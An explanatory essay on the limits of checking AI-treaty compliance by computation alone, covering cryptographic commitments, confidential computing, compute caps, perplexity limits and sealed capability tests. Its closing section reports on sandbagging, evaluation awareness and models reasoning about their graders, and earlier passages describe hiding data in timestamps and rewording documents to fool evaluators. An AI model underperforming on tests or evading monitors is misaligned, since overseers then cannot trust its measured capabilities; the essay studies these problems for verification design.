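# The limits of purely digital verification of AI compliance

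## How digital verification works, and why its rules must be computations

Purely digital verification of AI compliance is a family of proposals for checking, by computer alone, whether a state or company is keeping a rule about artificial intelligence. The rule might limit the size of the models people train, the data used to train them, or how the models are used. The Prover must show that it is keeping the rule, and the Verifier checks. Two countries that sign a treaty will usually each play both roles. The proposals use different hardware but share an outline. The Prover's computers produce a sealed record of their work, and software that both sides have agreed on examines it. The Verifier learns whether the Prover kept the rule and, if all goes well, nothing else.

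The demand for such a system comes from mistrust. Companies bound by a rule want their rivals bound by it too, and a government may refuse to restrain its own industry until it can see other governments doing the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), a short summary of work by a research group at the University of Oxford, adds that an inspector standing beside a machine without special tools can learn almost nothing about what it is computing. An inspector can measure a missile's length and weight, but the computers running a training run, the long computation that turns data into an AI model, look from the outside like any others.

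### Proof against secrecy

So the Verifier needs the computation's data and code, which are what the Prover least wants to hand over. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 study by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford group and many outside institutions, describes a tradeoff between transparency and security that has hindered inspections before. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. One of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol is that inspectors would have had to collect information on the civilian biotechnology industry, perhaps including its trade secrets.

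The Verifier also has secrets. If the Prover sees the questions in a safety test beforehand, it can train the model to pass. But if the Prover runs its models on questions it can't see, the Verifier could use those questions to learn the Prover's secrets. Harack and colleagues give the example of a Verifier that uses a supposed compliance test to find out whether a military model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern.

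### Commitments, attestation, confidential computing and perimeters

The solution, if there is one, relies on cryptography and special hardware, and it works on digital objects. A digital object is anything stored as bits that a check can take as input, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its training data, a log, a transcript, or video footage. A digital operation is a computation on such objects that returns a result. It can be anything from adding a column of numbers to running an AI model that reads text.

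The simplest tool is the cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from data that fixes the data without revealing it. Suppose the Prover's log contains one number, 4217, and the agreed recipe is to square it and keep the last four digits. The square is 17,783,089, so the Prover hands over 3089 and keeps 4217 private. If the Prover opens the log a month later and claims the number was always 3217, anyone can run the recipe again, get 9089 and see that the number has changed.

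This toy is too weak for real use. The number 5783 also yields 3089, so a Prover who planned ahead could substitute it for the original number. A Verifier could also run the recipe on every number below ten thousand and narrow the possibilities to eight. Real schemes replace the squaring with a hash function, a one-way scrambling procedure whose output is long enough to make finding a second matching input impractical. They can also mix a long random number into the data so that the Verifier can't recover it by guessing. Where the stakes are extreme, Harack and colleagues suggest running several hash functions side by side. The commitment stays short however large the data, so a single line of characters can commit a Prover to a petabyte of training text.

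Once the Verifier receives a commitment, the record it covers is fixed, but the record may still be false. A Prover can commit to a forged log as easily as to an accurate one, so the commitment has to come from hardware that the Verifier has reason to trust.

Remote attestation, one source of that trust, lets a machine prove to a distant party which code it is running. The chip contains a private key, signs a fingerprint of its own software with that key, and sends the signature to the Verifier, who can check it without knowing where the chip is. If the Prover has extracted the key, however, a tampered machine can produce signatures that pass this check.

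Confidential computing builds on attestation. It runs agreed code on hardware that can prove which code ran and that keeps the data secret, even from the machine's operator. Two parties can each put secret material into such a machine, and only the result comes out. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already offer this, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it good enough today for low-sensitivity work on a limited scale. It is not secure enough for state secrets. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia does not intend the Hopper version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and someone who samples a chip's power consumption a thousand times a second can extract data from it even with the protection on.

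All of this does little good if the Prover can secretly move data in or out of the building. A digital perimeter is a boundary around computers that no data can cross unnoticed. Engineers could make one by cutting a site off from every network (an air gap), recording commitments to all traffic through the gateway, forcing all traffic through encryption to which each side holds a key, or combining commitments and encryption. Even then, a determined Prover might hide messages in the last digits of timestamps, which look like noise. Harack and colleagues therefore call the perimeter imperfect and say it needs other mechanisms alongside it.

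### The Oxford scheme, step by step

The Oxford report combines these tools in a system with two data centres, one on the Prover's territory and one on neutral ground. Inspectors for both sides examine the hardware in each centre, then cameras and other sensors monitor it for tampering. A round of verification runs as follows.

1. The Prover trains or runs its models in its own data centre, inside a digital perimeter. As the work proceeds, the hardware produces commitments to the inputs, the outputs and the code. The commitments go to the Verifier, and the readable records stay with the Prover.
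2. When a check falls due, the Prover sends the records in encrypted form to the neutral data centre, which has a perimeter of its own. Software there opens them under confidential computing, recomputes the commitments and compares them with the ones the Verifier already holds. An altered record no longer matches.
3. The Verifier supplies its test material, also encrypted. Reviewers from both sides have already approved the code that will bring the records and the tests together, and the Prover can refuse code that it does not trust.
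4. The code runs and releases a short result to both sides.
5. The neutral data centre deletes the records, in a way that the parties can confirm.

The commitments in step 1 can come from the AI chips themselves, through confidential computing, or from networking equipment that logs the traffic between the main machines. Two cautious states might want both. Harack and colleagues calculate the benefit of combining two independent safeguards. If a cheat has a 20 per cent chance of getting past one and a 5 per cent chance of getting past the other, the chance of getting past both is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 per cent. This calculation only works if the safeguards are independent, and safeguards that rely on the same key would all fail together if it were stolen.

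The parties can negotiate when the Prover opens its records. The Prover can commit to them today and open them next year, when they are less sensitive, but a violation could go unseen until then.

Nobody is known to have built the whole system. Harack and colleagues guess that a crash programme could cover a small number of key data centres in about a year, and that a sturdier, broader version would take one to three years of intense effort. They acknowledge that the neutral data centre is the crux, and that it is not yet clear whether anyone can make one secure enough for two hostile states.

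### Why a rule has to be a function

Even if the hardware works perfectly, the steps above restrict the kinds of rules the design can check.

The checking code receives only bits. If a fact relevant to the rule arose in a meeting, a laboratory or somebody's head, the code can use it only after someone has put it in a file and added that file to the record.

Both sides must also approve the code before it runs, so the complete method for deciding a case has to exist before anyone opens the record. The Prover cannot safely let the Verifier make up questions along the way, because even yes-or-no answers reveal information that accumulates. Harack and colleagues imagine a Verifier that writes a test for whether the Prover's software uses a certain algorithm. The answer reveals one fact about how the Prover builds its models, and a suite of such tests might reveal a lot.

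A human investigator could work around both restrictions by asking for background or by noticing something odd. But secrecy keeps people away from the records: an operator can wipe a computer's memory, and nobody can wipe an inspector's. So does sheer volume. Training sets and finished models run from gigabytes to petabytes, and it is doubtful that a person could find anything in them that the person's own software had missed. (The Oxford report does allow for human assessors, under tight confinement, as an exception.)

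Let *x* be the records that the Prover opens and *t* the Verifier's test material. A checkable rule is a function *f* for which *f*(*x*, *t*) is always "complies", "violates" or, for cases that the code cannot decide, "refer onward". "Developers shall act responsibly" becomes a checkable rule only when someone supplies such a function.

Harack and colleagues list three limits on their scheme. One is that "all rules must be operationalized in digital operations over digital objects", though they note that these operations can be enormously complex, and mention a specialised AI system that reads text or watches video feeds. The other two are that the scheme cannot by itself verify computations that use external tools such as the Internet, and that it presumes software alone can do the checking.

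### The same requirement in other hardware

Two designs with quite different hardware suggest that all this also holds outside the neutral data centre.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) moves the check to the chip. Its device, called flexHEG, encloses an AI chip and a guarantee processor in a tamper-proof casing. The guarantee processor is a small computer that sits between the chip and the outside world and has access to everything that passes between them. It issues signed receipts for pieces of work. Processors on many chips can then merge their receipts into one summary claim, which might reveal only that these devices have followed a certain ruleset up to a certain date. If anyone tries to break open the casing, the device erases its secret keys. The device can also block a forbidden computation before it happens, whereas the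 Oxford scheme in its basic form detects one afterwards.

Co-author David Dalrymple's original idea went further. Chips would enforce an internationally agreed ruleset entirely by themselves and report to no authority. Petrie and colleagues conclude that this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions, partly because of problems with the rules rather than the hardware. Malicious intent is not a technical property observable on a chip, and many safety properties of advanced models are too loosely defined for a device to evaluate automatically while an opponent tries to fool it. When no program can derive the general claim from the detailed receipts, the fallback is to show the receipts to the Verifier's representative, which reduces privacy.

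The other design assumes, more pessimistically, that two rival powers are unlikely ever to trust the same complicated chip. It therefore leaves the AI hardware unchanged and taps the cables. Passive splitters copy the light in the optical fibres that lead in and out of a group of AI servers, and a simple device with fixed logic turns the copied traffic into hashes. The Verifier receives only the hashes, while the Prover keeps the traffic. When the Verifier challenges a random selection of hashes, the Prover has to feed the matching data into a closed auditing environment on the Prover's premises. Each side runs its own machines there and cross-checks the other's output, so the only parts that both must trust are analogue ones, which are simple enough to take apart and inspect.

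The advantage of this division of labour is that the parties can replace the auditing software as they learn, while the taps never change. They can also run the new version over old records to look for tricks that an earlier one missed. The software still only computes on stored traffic. It can check mechanically whether a running model is on an approved list. Deciding whether a new model belongs on that list takes judgement, and in purely digital verification that judgement must also come from a program, perhaps an AI agent acting as inspector.

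### Authentic, complete, compliant

A Verifier who receives the answer "complies" can still doubt it on three grounds, and the tools deal with them very unequally.

The record may not be authentic, meaning that the files being examined may not be the ones the Prover's machines produced. Commitments and attestation address this problem directly, and they are strong safeguards as long as the hardware is not compromised.

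The Prover's commitments may be incomplete. If it commits to four hundred training logs, the Verifier still can't tell whether there is another in a building it has never heard of. Proving that a log doesn't exist is harder than producing one that does, because the Prover has to account for every place it might be. Inspections and a perimeter provide much of this assurance at a known site. Across a whole country, the Verifier depends on satellites, intelligence services and estimates of total computing power. Because that total is finite, the more of it the Prover accounts for, the less remains for hidden work. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a Verifier should be by a flawless system that covers 80 per cent of the Prover's hardware, and answer that it depends on the political purpose of the agreement. The network-tap proposal treats secret data centres as a separate problem, more political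 than technical.

The verifier must also determine whether the record satisfies the rule. Even an authentic and complete record can leave this unsettled, and better locks and sensors on the data centre do not help. Whether it can be settled depends on the rule and on the function used in its place.

### Vague rules and AI readers

Suppose an agreement bans ten thousand stolen patient files from all training data. The function is easy to write. It hashes every file in the training set, compares the results with the hashes of the stolen files, and returns "violates" on a match. (It is also easy to dodge, since one changed comma produces a different hash.)

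Now suppose that the agreement bans the medical records of all real patients. No list covers them, and no programmer could define a medical record in ordinary code. But an AI model can read each document and give an answer, and this is still a digital operation, with bits as input and output. If the weights, the instructions and the source of randomness are fixed, a second run can in principle reproduce the first exactly, though this takes engineering effort. Both sides can study the model beforehand and agree to use it. A model in this role is an AI evaluator. It reads text, code, images or video and judges whether the Prover kept the rule.

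Vagueness alone does not make a rule impossible to verify digitally. Petrie and colleagues seem stricter on this than the Oxford report, because they expect trouble with any claim that nobody can state in precise technical terms. But they also suggest that an AI agent might one day study the detailed receipts for the Verifier and pass on only its main conclusion, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Their worry is about opponents, and it is justified, because a Prover that has reviewed the evaluator's code can test reworded documents against it until they pass. The Verifier can prevent this by keeping part of the evaluator hidden, but that gives the Prover a new reason to wonder what the hidden part is for. Replacing "no patients' records" with "nothing that this evaluator flags" makes the rule computable, but does not ensure that the evaluator flags the right documents.

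### How a rule escapes

There are three ways in which a rule can escape digital checking, and the ban on patients' records could fail in any of them.

Verification can fail because of an **absent fact**, one that decides compliance but is not in the record. If the agreement makes an exception for patients who consented, and they signed on paper in a clinic, software cannot find their consent in the training data. Harack et al. and Petrie et al. both give an example from computer security, in which a model searches a system for weaknesses. The computation can be the same whether the person using the model means to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. A more capable evaluator would not help in such cases. The remedy, where one exists, is to add the fact to the record, for instance with a signed digital consent form, but the Verifier then has to ask who vouches for the form.

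An **unreliable reading** occurs when the record contains the deciding fact but no available operation can extract it dependably. For example, a case history without a name may still identify the patient through a rare disease, a village and a date. An evaluator will catch some of these documents and miss others. Better models can reduce this problem and may eventually eliminate it for a given rule.

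A rule has an **unsettled meaning** when the record is complete and the evaluator may understand it fully, but the rule does not settle the case until someone with authority decides. For example, a rule about "medical records" may not settle whether the term covers an invented case history that a model composed after studying thousands of real ones. This problem can look like an unreliable reading, because evaluators give conflicting answers in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to give the full record to competent people with plenty of time. The fault lies with the evaluator if these people agree, and with the rule if they keep disagreeing about what it covers. A ruling on what the rule covers can then make the case easy to decide by computation.

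Unreliable reading is the easiest of the three for testers to measure, and they need two numbers to do it. **Recall** is the share of real violations that an evaluator flags, and the **false-alarm rate** is the share of compliant items that it flags. Neither means much alone, since an evaluator that flags everything has perfect recall.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents are real patients' records. An evaluator that flags 90 of the 100 has a recall of 90 per cent, and if it also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless documents, its false-alarm rate is 1 per cent. A little under half of its 189 flags are correct. If the Prover is nearly honest and only 10 of the 10,000 documents are forbidden, the same evaluator flags 9 of them and about 100 harmless ones, so about eleven of every twelve flags are wrong.

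Both figures also come from prepared test collections, whereas in a real inspection the Prover chooses what the evaluator will read, so recall against a cheating Prover may be well below the published number. False alarms matter too, because an agreement between states will soon collapse if the Verifier treats every flag as a breach. Referring doubtful cases for further review is less drastic, but if the reviewer is human, each referral shows a person some of the material that the Prover agreed to show only to a machine.

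## A cap on training compute

A cap on training compute looks like the easiest AI rule to check by computer. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. A log can record how many the chips perform, and a program can compare the total with the cap. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists total compute first among the things a Verifier could learn by monitoring training.

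The two best-known laws with a training-compute threshold don't forbid training above it. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point), and the extra duties that follow have applied since August 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Under the EU Act, a developer can argue that its model doesn't deserve the label, and the European Commission can apply the label to a model below the threshold, so people make the final decision. A treaty could count operations in the same way but make either number a strict limit and use software alone to determine compliance.

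### What goes into the count

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that it trains on. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working backwards through the model to correct the error takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

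For a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) trained on 15 trillion tokens of text (1.5 × 10¹³), the formula gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 10% below the EU threshold.

But the formula covers only the main training run. The developer may have used another model to write some of the training text (synthetic data). The main run was probably followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. If these steps add 20 per cent, the total is 1.08 × 10²⁵, which puts the model over the cap.

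The model in this example is over the EU Act's threshold, because one of the Act's recitals counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning along with the main run. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention synthetic data. Suppose a model used ten times as much compute, with the extra 20 per cent split evenly between reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Its total would be 9.9 × 10²⁵ on a literal reading of SB 53, just under California's threshold, but 1.08 × 10²⁶ if counted by the EU's method, just over it.

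A less obvious choice is whether to count repeated calculations. To save memory, many developers throw away intermediate results and calculate them again when they need them. If the chips repeat the whole forward calculation, they perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, and the main run in the first example uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations without producing a better model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, treats duplicated operations as a problem that compute accounting has to solve. A drafter also has to decide whether to count crashed runs, abandoned experiments, and the compute behind an older model whose answers the new one learned from.

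All of these are unsettled meaning in a mild form.

### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how much honest programmers can differ when they code the same numerical rule, in this case a speed limit. They gave 52 programmers the speed record of a Toyota Prius over an hour-long commute and a file of the speed limits along the way. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets.

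One of the three groups had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. The third worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed, and also got a spoken briefing. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks for the work.

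*Strict-ish liability?*, the Oxford Uehiro Centre's commentary on the experiment, reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Programs written to the letter of the law were especially likely to issue far more tickets than a police officer would.

The programmers all read the data correctly, but they disagreed about whether to count a long run of readings over the speed limit as one offence or hundreds. They also had to decide whether to allow a margin, as police officers usually do. One reason to allow it was that, on hills during the commute, the car exceeded the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it.

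A compute cap raises both questions. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, releases it, trains it for another 3 × 10²⁴ and releases the result under a new name. That could count as one model above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold or two below it. And if the meters are accurate to 5 per cent, somebody has to decide how to treat a reading of 1.02 × 10²⁵, since the true total could be on either side of the threshold.

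These students had no legal training, and the law they coded wasn't written with software in mind, so the spread among professionals might be smaller, though it probably wouldn't vanish. In *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, Escher reports preliminary results from a later experiment in which experts in law and in computer science turned a statute into an advice tool. They too varied considerably in how they understood and encoded the statute.

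Shay and colleagues recommend careful specification and rigorous testing, both of which are feasible for a treaty. The parties can agree on the counting program and a set of worked cases before any training begins. The compute used in a *known* training run would then be about as easy to verify as any fact about AI is likely to be.

### Chips outside the count

The trouble is the word "known", because a log from monitored chips says nothing about the rest.

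Much of the current thinking on verifying a cap on training compute comes from Shavit's proposal. Under it, the chip's built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The Prover keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When an inspector finds a snapshot, the Prover has to produce the transcript that explains it. The two sides then securely repeat some of the training to check that the transcript would have led to that snapshot.

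Inspectors can catch a violation by opening a random sample of chips rather than all of them. Suppose the Prover owns 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a forbidden run. If inspectors pick 300 at random, the chance that at least one was used in the run is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

That calculation assumes that the chips used in the violation are on the list. If they are in an unlisted warehouse, no sample of the list will catch them, however large. So Shavit's scheme also tracks chips from the factory onwards, to stop anyone from amassing them in secret and understating the total. Tracking can't do much about chips that were sold before it began. Hundreds of thousands were already on the market in 2023, many without the necessary security features and some that governments may never locate. Shavit concedes that these chips limit how small a training run the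 system can reliably detect.

A modern AI chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in real training. At that rate, a thousand chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and nearly eight years to reach 10²⁶. Ten thousand chips would reach 10²⁶ in about 290 days. A Verifier therefore has to rule out a secret stock of around ten thousand chips for the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or around one thousand for the European threshold of 10²⁵.

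Baker and colleagues divide verification into declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, the Verifier checks that the Prover's account of the work is true and that the work obeys the rules. For undeclared uses, the Verifier must account for everything known data centres do and establish that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

Compute accounting checks whether the declared jobs at known data centres explain all the computing done there. The Verifier establishes how many chips a site has and how fast they run. Sensors such as power meters indicate how hard the chips are working. The Verifier also reruns parts of the declared jobs on separate computers that both sides trust, to see how much compute they should have used. If the declared jobs account for all of the site's activity, the site had no compute left over for a secret one.

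The accounting has to be very accurate, though. A site with 100,000 chips of the kind described above performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. An error of 1 per cent leaves 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations unexplained, enough to train a model above the EU threshold. Baker and colleagues list as an open research challenge how to estimate, from a description of a job and the computers, how efficiently the job could run and how much power it should draw. If the estimate is loose, a Prover can declare a deliberately wasteful program and use the spare capacity for something else.

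All this depends on knowing physical facts, such as whether the meter is on the right cable, whether the chips are the model on the label, and whether the building has a second power supply. The software that processes the readings can't check whether the sensor was in the right place. Hidden sites may have no sensor at all, so verification there depends largely on people. Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. They also expect Provers to be able to get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research has advanced a good deal.

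So completeness is an absent fact, and a stubborn one.

### Whether the number still tracks the danger

Legislators chose training compute as a proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tended to be more capable, and because a count is easier to agree on than a judgement about capability. Baker and colleagues warn that even robust proof that a model was trained with fewer than some number of operations would not settle whether the technical rule addresses the concern behind it.

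In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The count reportedly includes reinforcement learning, so a narrow definition of training doesn't explain the low totals. A Prover could therefore have kept to a cap of 10²⁶ operations, with flawless logs and no hidden chips, and still have released some of the most capable models of the year.

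The word "most" does not rule out that the very largest models used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). One company's efficiency also may not be typical.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. Developers could then reach the capability that a fixed threshold was supposed to mark while staying below the threshold.

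Lowering the threshold would help only temporarily. At a sixfold gain per year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress, after which another cut is needed. Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on a statement by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish. McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the regulations.

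Each cut also makes completeness harder to establish. When the threshold falls tenfold, a cheat needs a tenth as many hidden chips: one thousand instead of ten thousand in the example above, and soon a hundred. backslashN therefore took Kaplan's figure as bad news for international agreements that depend on compute verification. Many of them assume that dangerous training needs a cluster too large to hide. Compute is still a scarce and important input, and a cap on it would slow a Prover down. But a low count becomes weaker evidence every year that a model is not dangerous.

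### Perplexity instead of operations

If efficiency gains make the inputs to training an unreliable measure, an alternative is to measure the output. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this in a November 2026 post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which recommends perplexity as a measure that developers could share.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At each step in a passage it has never seen, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next, averaged over the passage. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 (in natural logarithms) and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

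OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they wouldn't cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone.

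A limit based on a model's loss has advantages for digital verification. The Prover supplies the model, the Verifier supplies secret text, and a short program inside the closed data centre returns one number, the model's loss on that text. More efficient training doesn't erode the limit, because a model that predicts text better gets a lower loss however little compute the developer used to train it.

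Kaplan wrote the post in reply to this proposal, welcoming the data but raising three objections to a limit based on loss. The most serious is that loss is measured on the raw model, before reinforcement learning, and much of the recent gain in capability came after that point. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many tests.

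| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the scores come from different test configurations, so they aren't perfectly comparable, but those differences probably don't explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved enormously.

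Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to make developers put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover and which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability. If so, the rule would encourage the kind of development it was meant to prevent.

The remaining objection is that a developer can change the measured loss by changing how it trains or tests the model, sometimes for innocent reasons. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the page into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67, and only the second has crossed Pachocki's line. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters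 instead would fix this particular problem.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to fix. Unusually, the Prover wants its model to look *worse* than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately absurd example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that text zero probability. An auditor would notice this, but catching subtler versions might require reading the training code and retraining the model a little to bring out its hidden capabilities. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating. For example, a developer might train its model to predict several tokens at once, either as legitimate research or as a way to worsen its score on ordinary prediction.

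Larsen and colleagues nevertheless think a perplexity limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party adjudicated it. They expect people to notice blatant gaming and amend the standard. That seems fair for a voluntary arrangement among a few companies, but it is less reassuring for two hostile states that have approved a fixed program in advance and have no adjudicator they both trust.

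They raise another problem, which also applies to compute caps. While a limit is in force, researchers can keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the agreement collapses, or someone steals the methods, AI capabilities could jump. A record of completed training runs wouldn't show that unused methods were accumulating.

Kaplan would replace the single compute limit with measures of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Capability is much closer to what a compute cap was meant to approximate. But measuring it requires testing the model, and the result depends on how the model behaves during the test, which isn't true of a count of operations. Kaplan wants outside auditors working inside the laboratories to check the results.

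## A limit on what a model can do

Kaplan's alternative to a compute cap is to test what the finished model can do. A treaty could turn this into a rule that no model may exceed a set level of some capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. The rule looks well suited to digital verification because model weights are digital, the tests run on a computer, and comparing a score with a limit is simple.

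Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list the main difficulties: testing the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and making the test effective. Hardware and cryptography can help a lot with the first two. But Scher and Thiergart warn that even if these tools solve both, many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify, because the science of testing models is young.

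### A test inside a sealed machine

Suppose an agreement forbids any model that can solve more than 40 of 100 hacking tasks of a certain difficulty. The Prover owns the model, the Verifier owns the tasks, and neither wants the other to see what it has.

The Prover sends its model and the Verifier sends its tasks, both encrypted, to a machine that runs confidential computing. There, a program that both sides have approved gives the model the tasks, marks the answers and releases only the word "complies" or "violates". The Prover doesn't learn what the tasks were, and the Verifier doesn't learn whether the model solved 3 of them or 39, which would reveal a lot about the state of the Prover's hacking programme.

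The Prover may still worry that some of the hidden tasks have nothing to do with hacking. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side could run its own evaluations on the other's hidden material. The Prover might supply a program that reads the tasks inside the machine and reports only whether they all concern hacking. The Verifier would then have to approve that program too.

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted machine. This cryptographic method convinces the Verifier of a statement, such as "this model solved at most 40 tasks", and reveals nothing else. Harack and colleagues consider it close to ideal but impractical at scale, because existing versions need enormous computing power. They are also unsure whether it could be used to answer most questions about AI governance.

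The machine can hash the weights it receives, and hardware in the Prover's data centres can report the hash of whatever model is running there. If the hashes match, the Prover hasn't sent a weaker model for testing. Any further training changes the hash and so requires a new test. This is inconvenient but necessary, because later training can add a lot of capability, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows. Petrie and colleagues propose building the tests into training, with chips that run them at intervals and halt training once a model crosses the limit.

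### What a low score leaves open

A model that breaks into 60 of 100 systems it has never seen has shown that it can break into systems. If it breaks into only 20, that may be the best it can do, or the tester may have used the wrong methods. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation, and it can involve clearer instructions, worked examples, extra tools, more time, or a short period of additional training.

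Let *s*(*m*, *e*) be the score of model *m* under elicitation method *e*. The capability that the rule is concerned with is the highest score that any available method would produce:

*C*(*m*) = max over *e* of *s*(*m*, *e*)

A test tries only some of the methods, so, luck aside, its result can't exceed *C*(*m*) and may fall well short of it. A score above the cap shows a violation, but a lower score doesn't show compliance, because an untried method might exceed the cap. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) likewise say that their own attempts to draw dangerous knowledge out of models give a lower bound on the worst case, and that other attacks would probably do better.

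(High scores need some care too. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on a widely used multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology. With four options per question, blind guessing would score 25.)

Their experiments also show that a low score can be misleading. Some of their models had undergone circuit breaking, extra training meant to scramble a model's internal processing whenever a dangerous subject comes up. These models did poorly on the biology questions, as intended. The researchers then trained them a little more on encyclopedia text unrelated to biological weapons, and the protection quickly wore off. A Verifier who had tested the models before the encyclopedia training would have recorded them as compliant, although most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

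Testing a model on the sealed machine can lower its score. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of research papers, then tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract. Models that had never learned the material still did well when given the abstract. A model on the sealed machine has no Internet access, while the same model in the outside world may have a search engine. The Verifier could supply reference documents with the questions, but would have to guess which ones matter.

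A model can also perform below its ability, which evaluators call sandbagging. Petrie and colleagues describe making tests robust against this as "a very difficult open problem", and Harack and colleagues list it among the open-ended challenges of model evaluation. Developers also have to consider it in their own testing. The assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

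Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI studied what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone might be grading or supervising it, outside the story that the test presents. It found that such reasoning increased across alignment tests, capability tests and games. OpenAI considers metagaming a prerequisite for getting around safeguards that depend on monitoring or training, though not harmful in itself. It also warns that models may stop writing these thoughts in a form that people can read. Even when a model writes that it is probably being tested, the Verifier can't tell from this how much that awareness changed the model's score, if at all.

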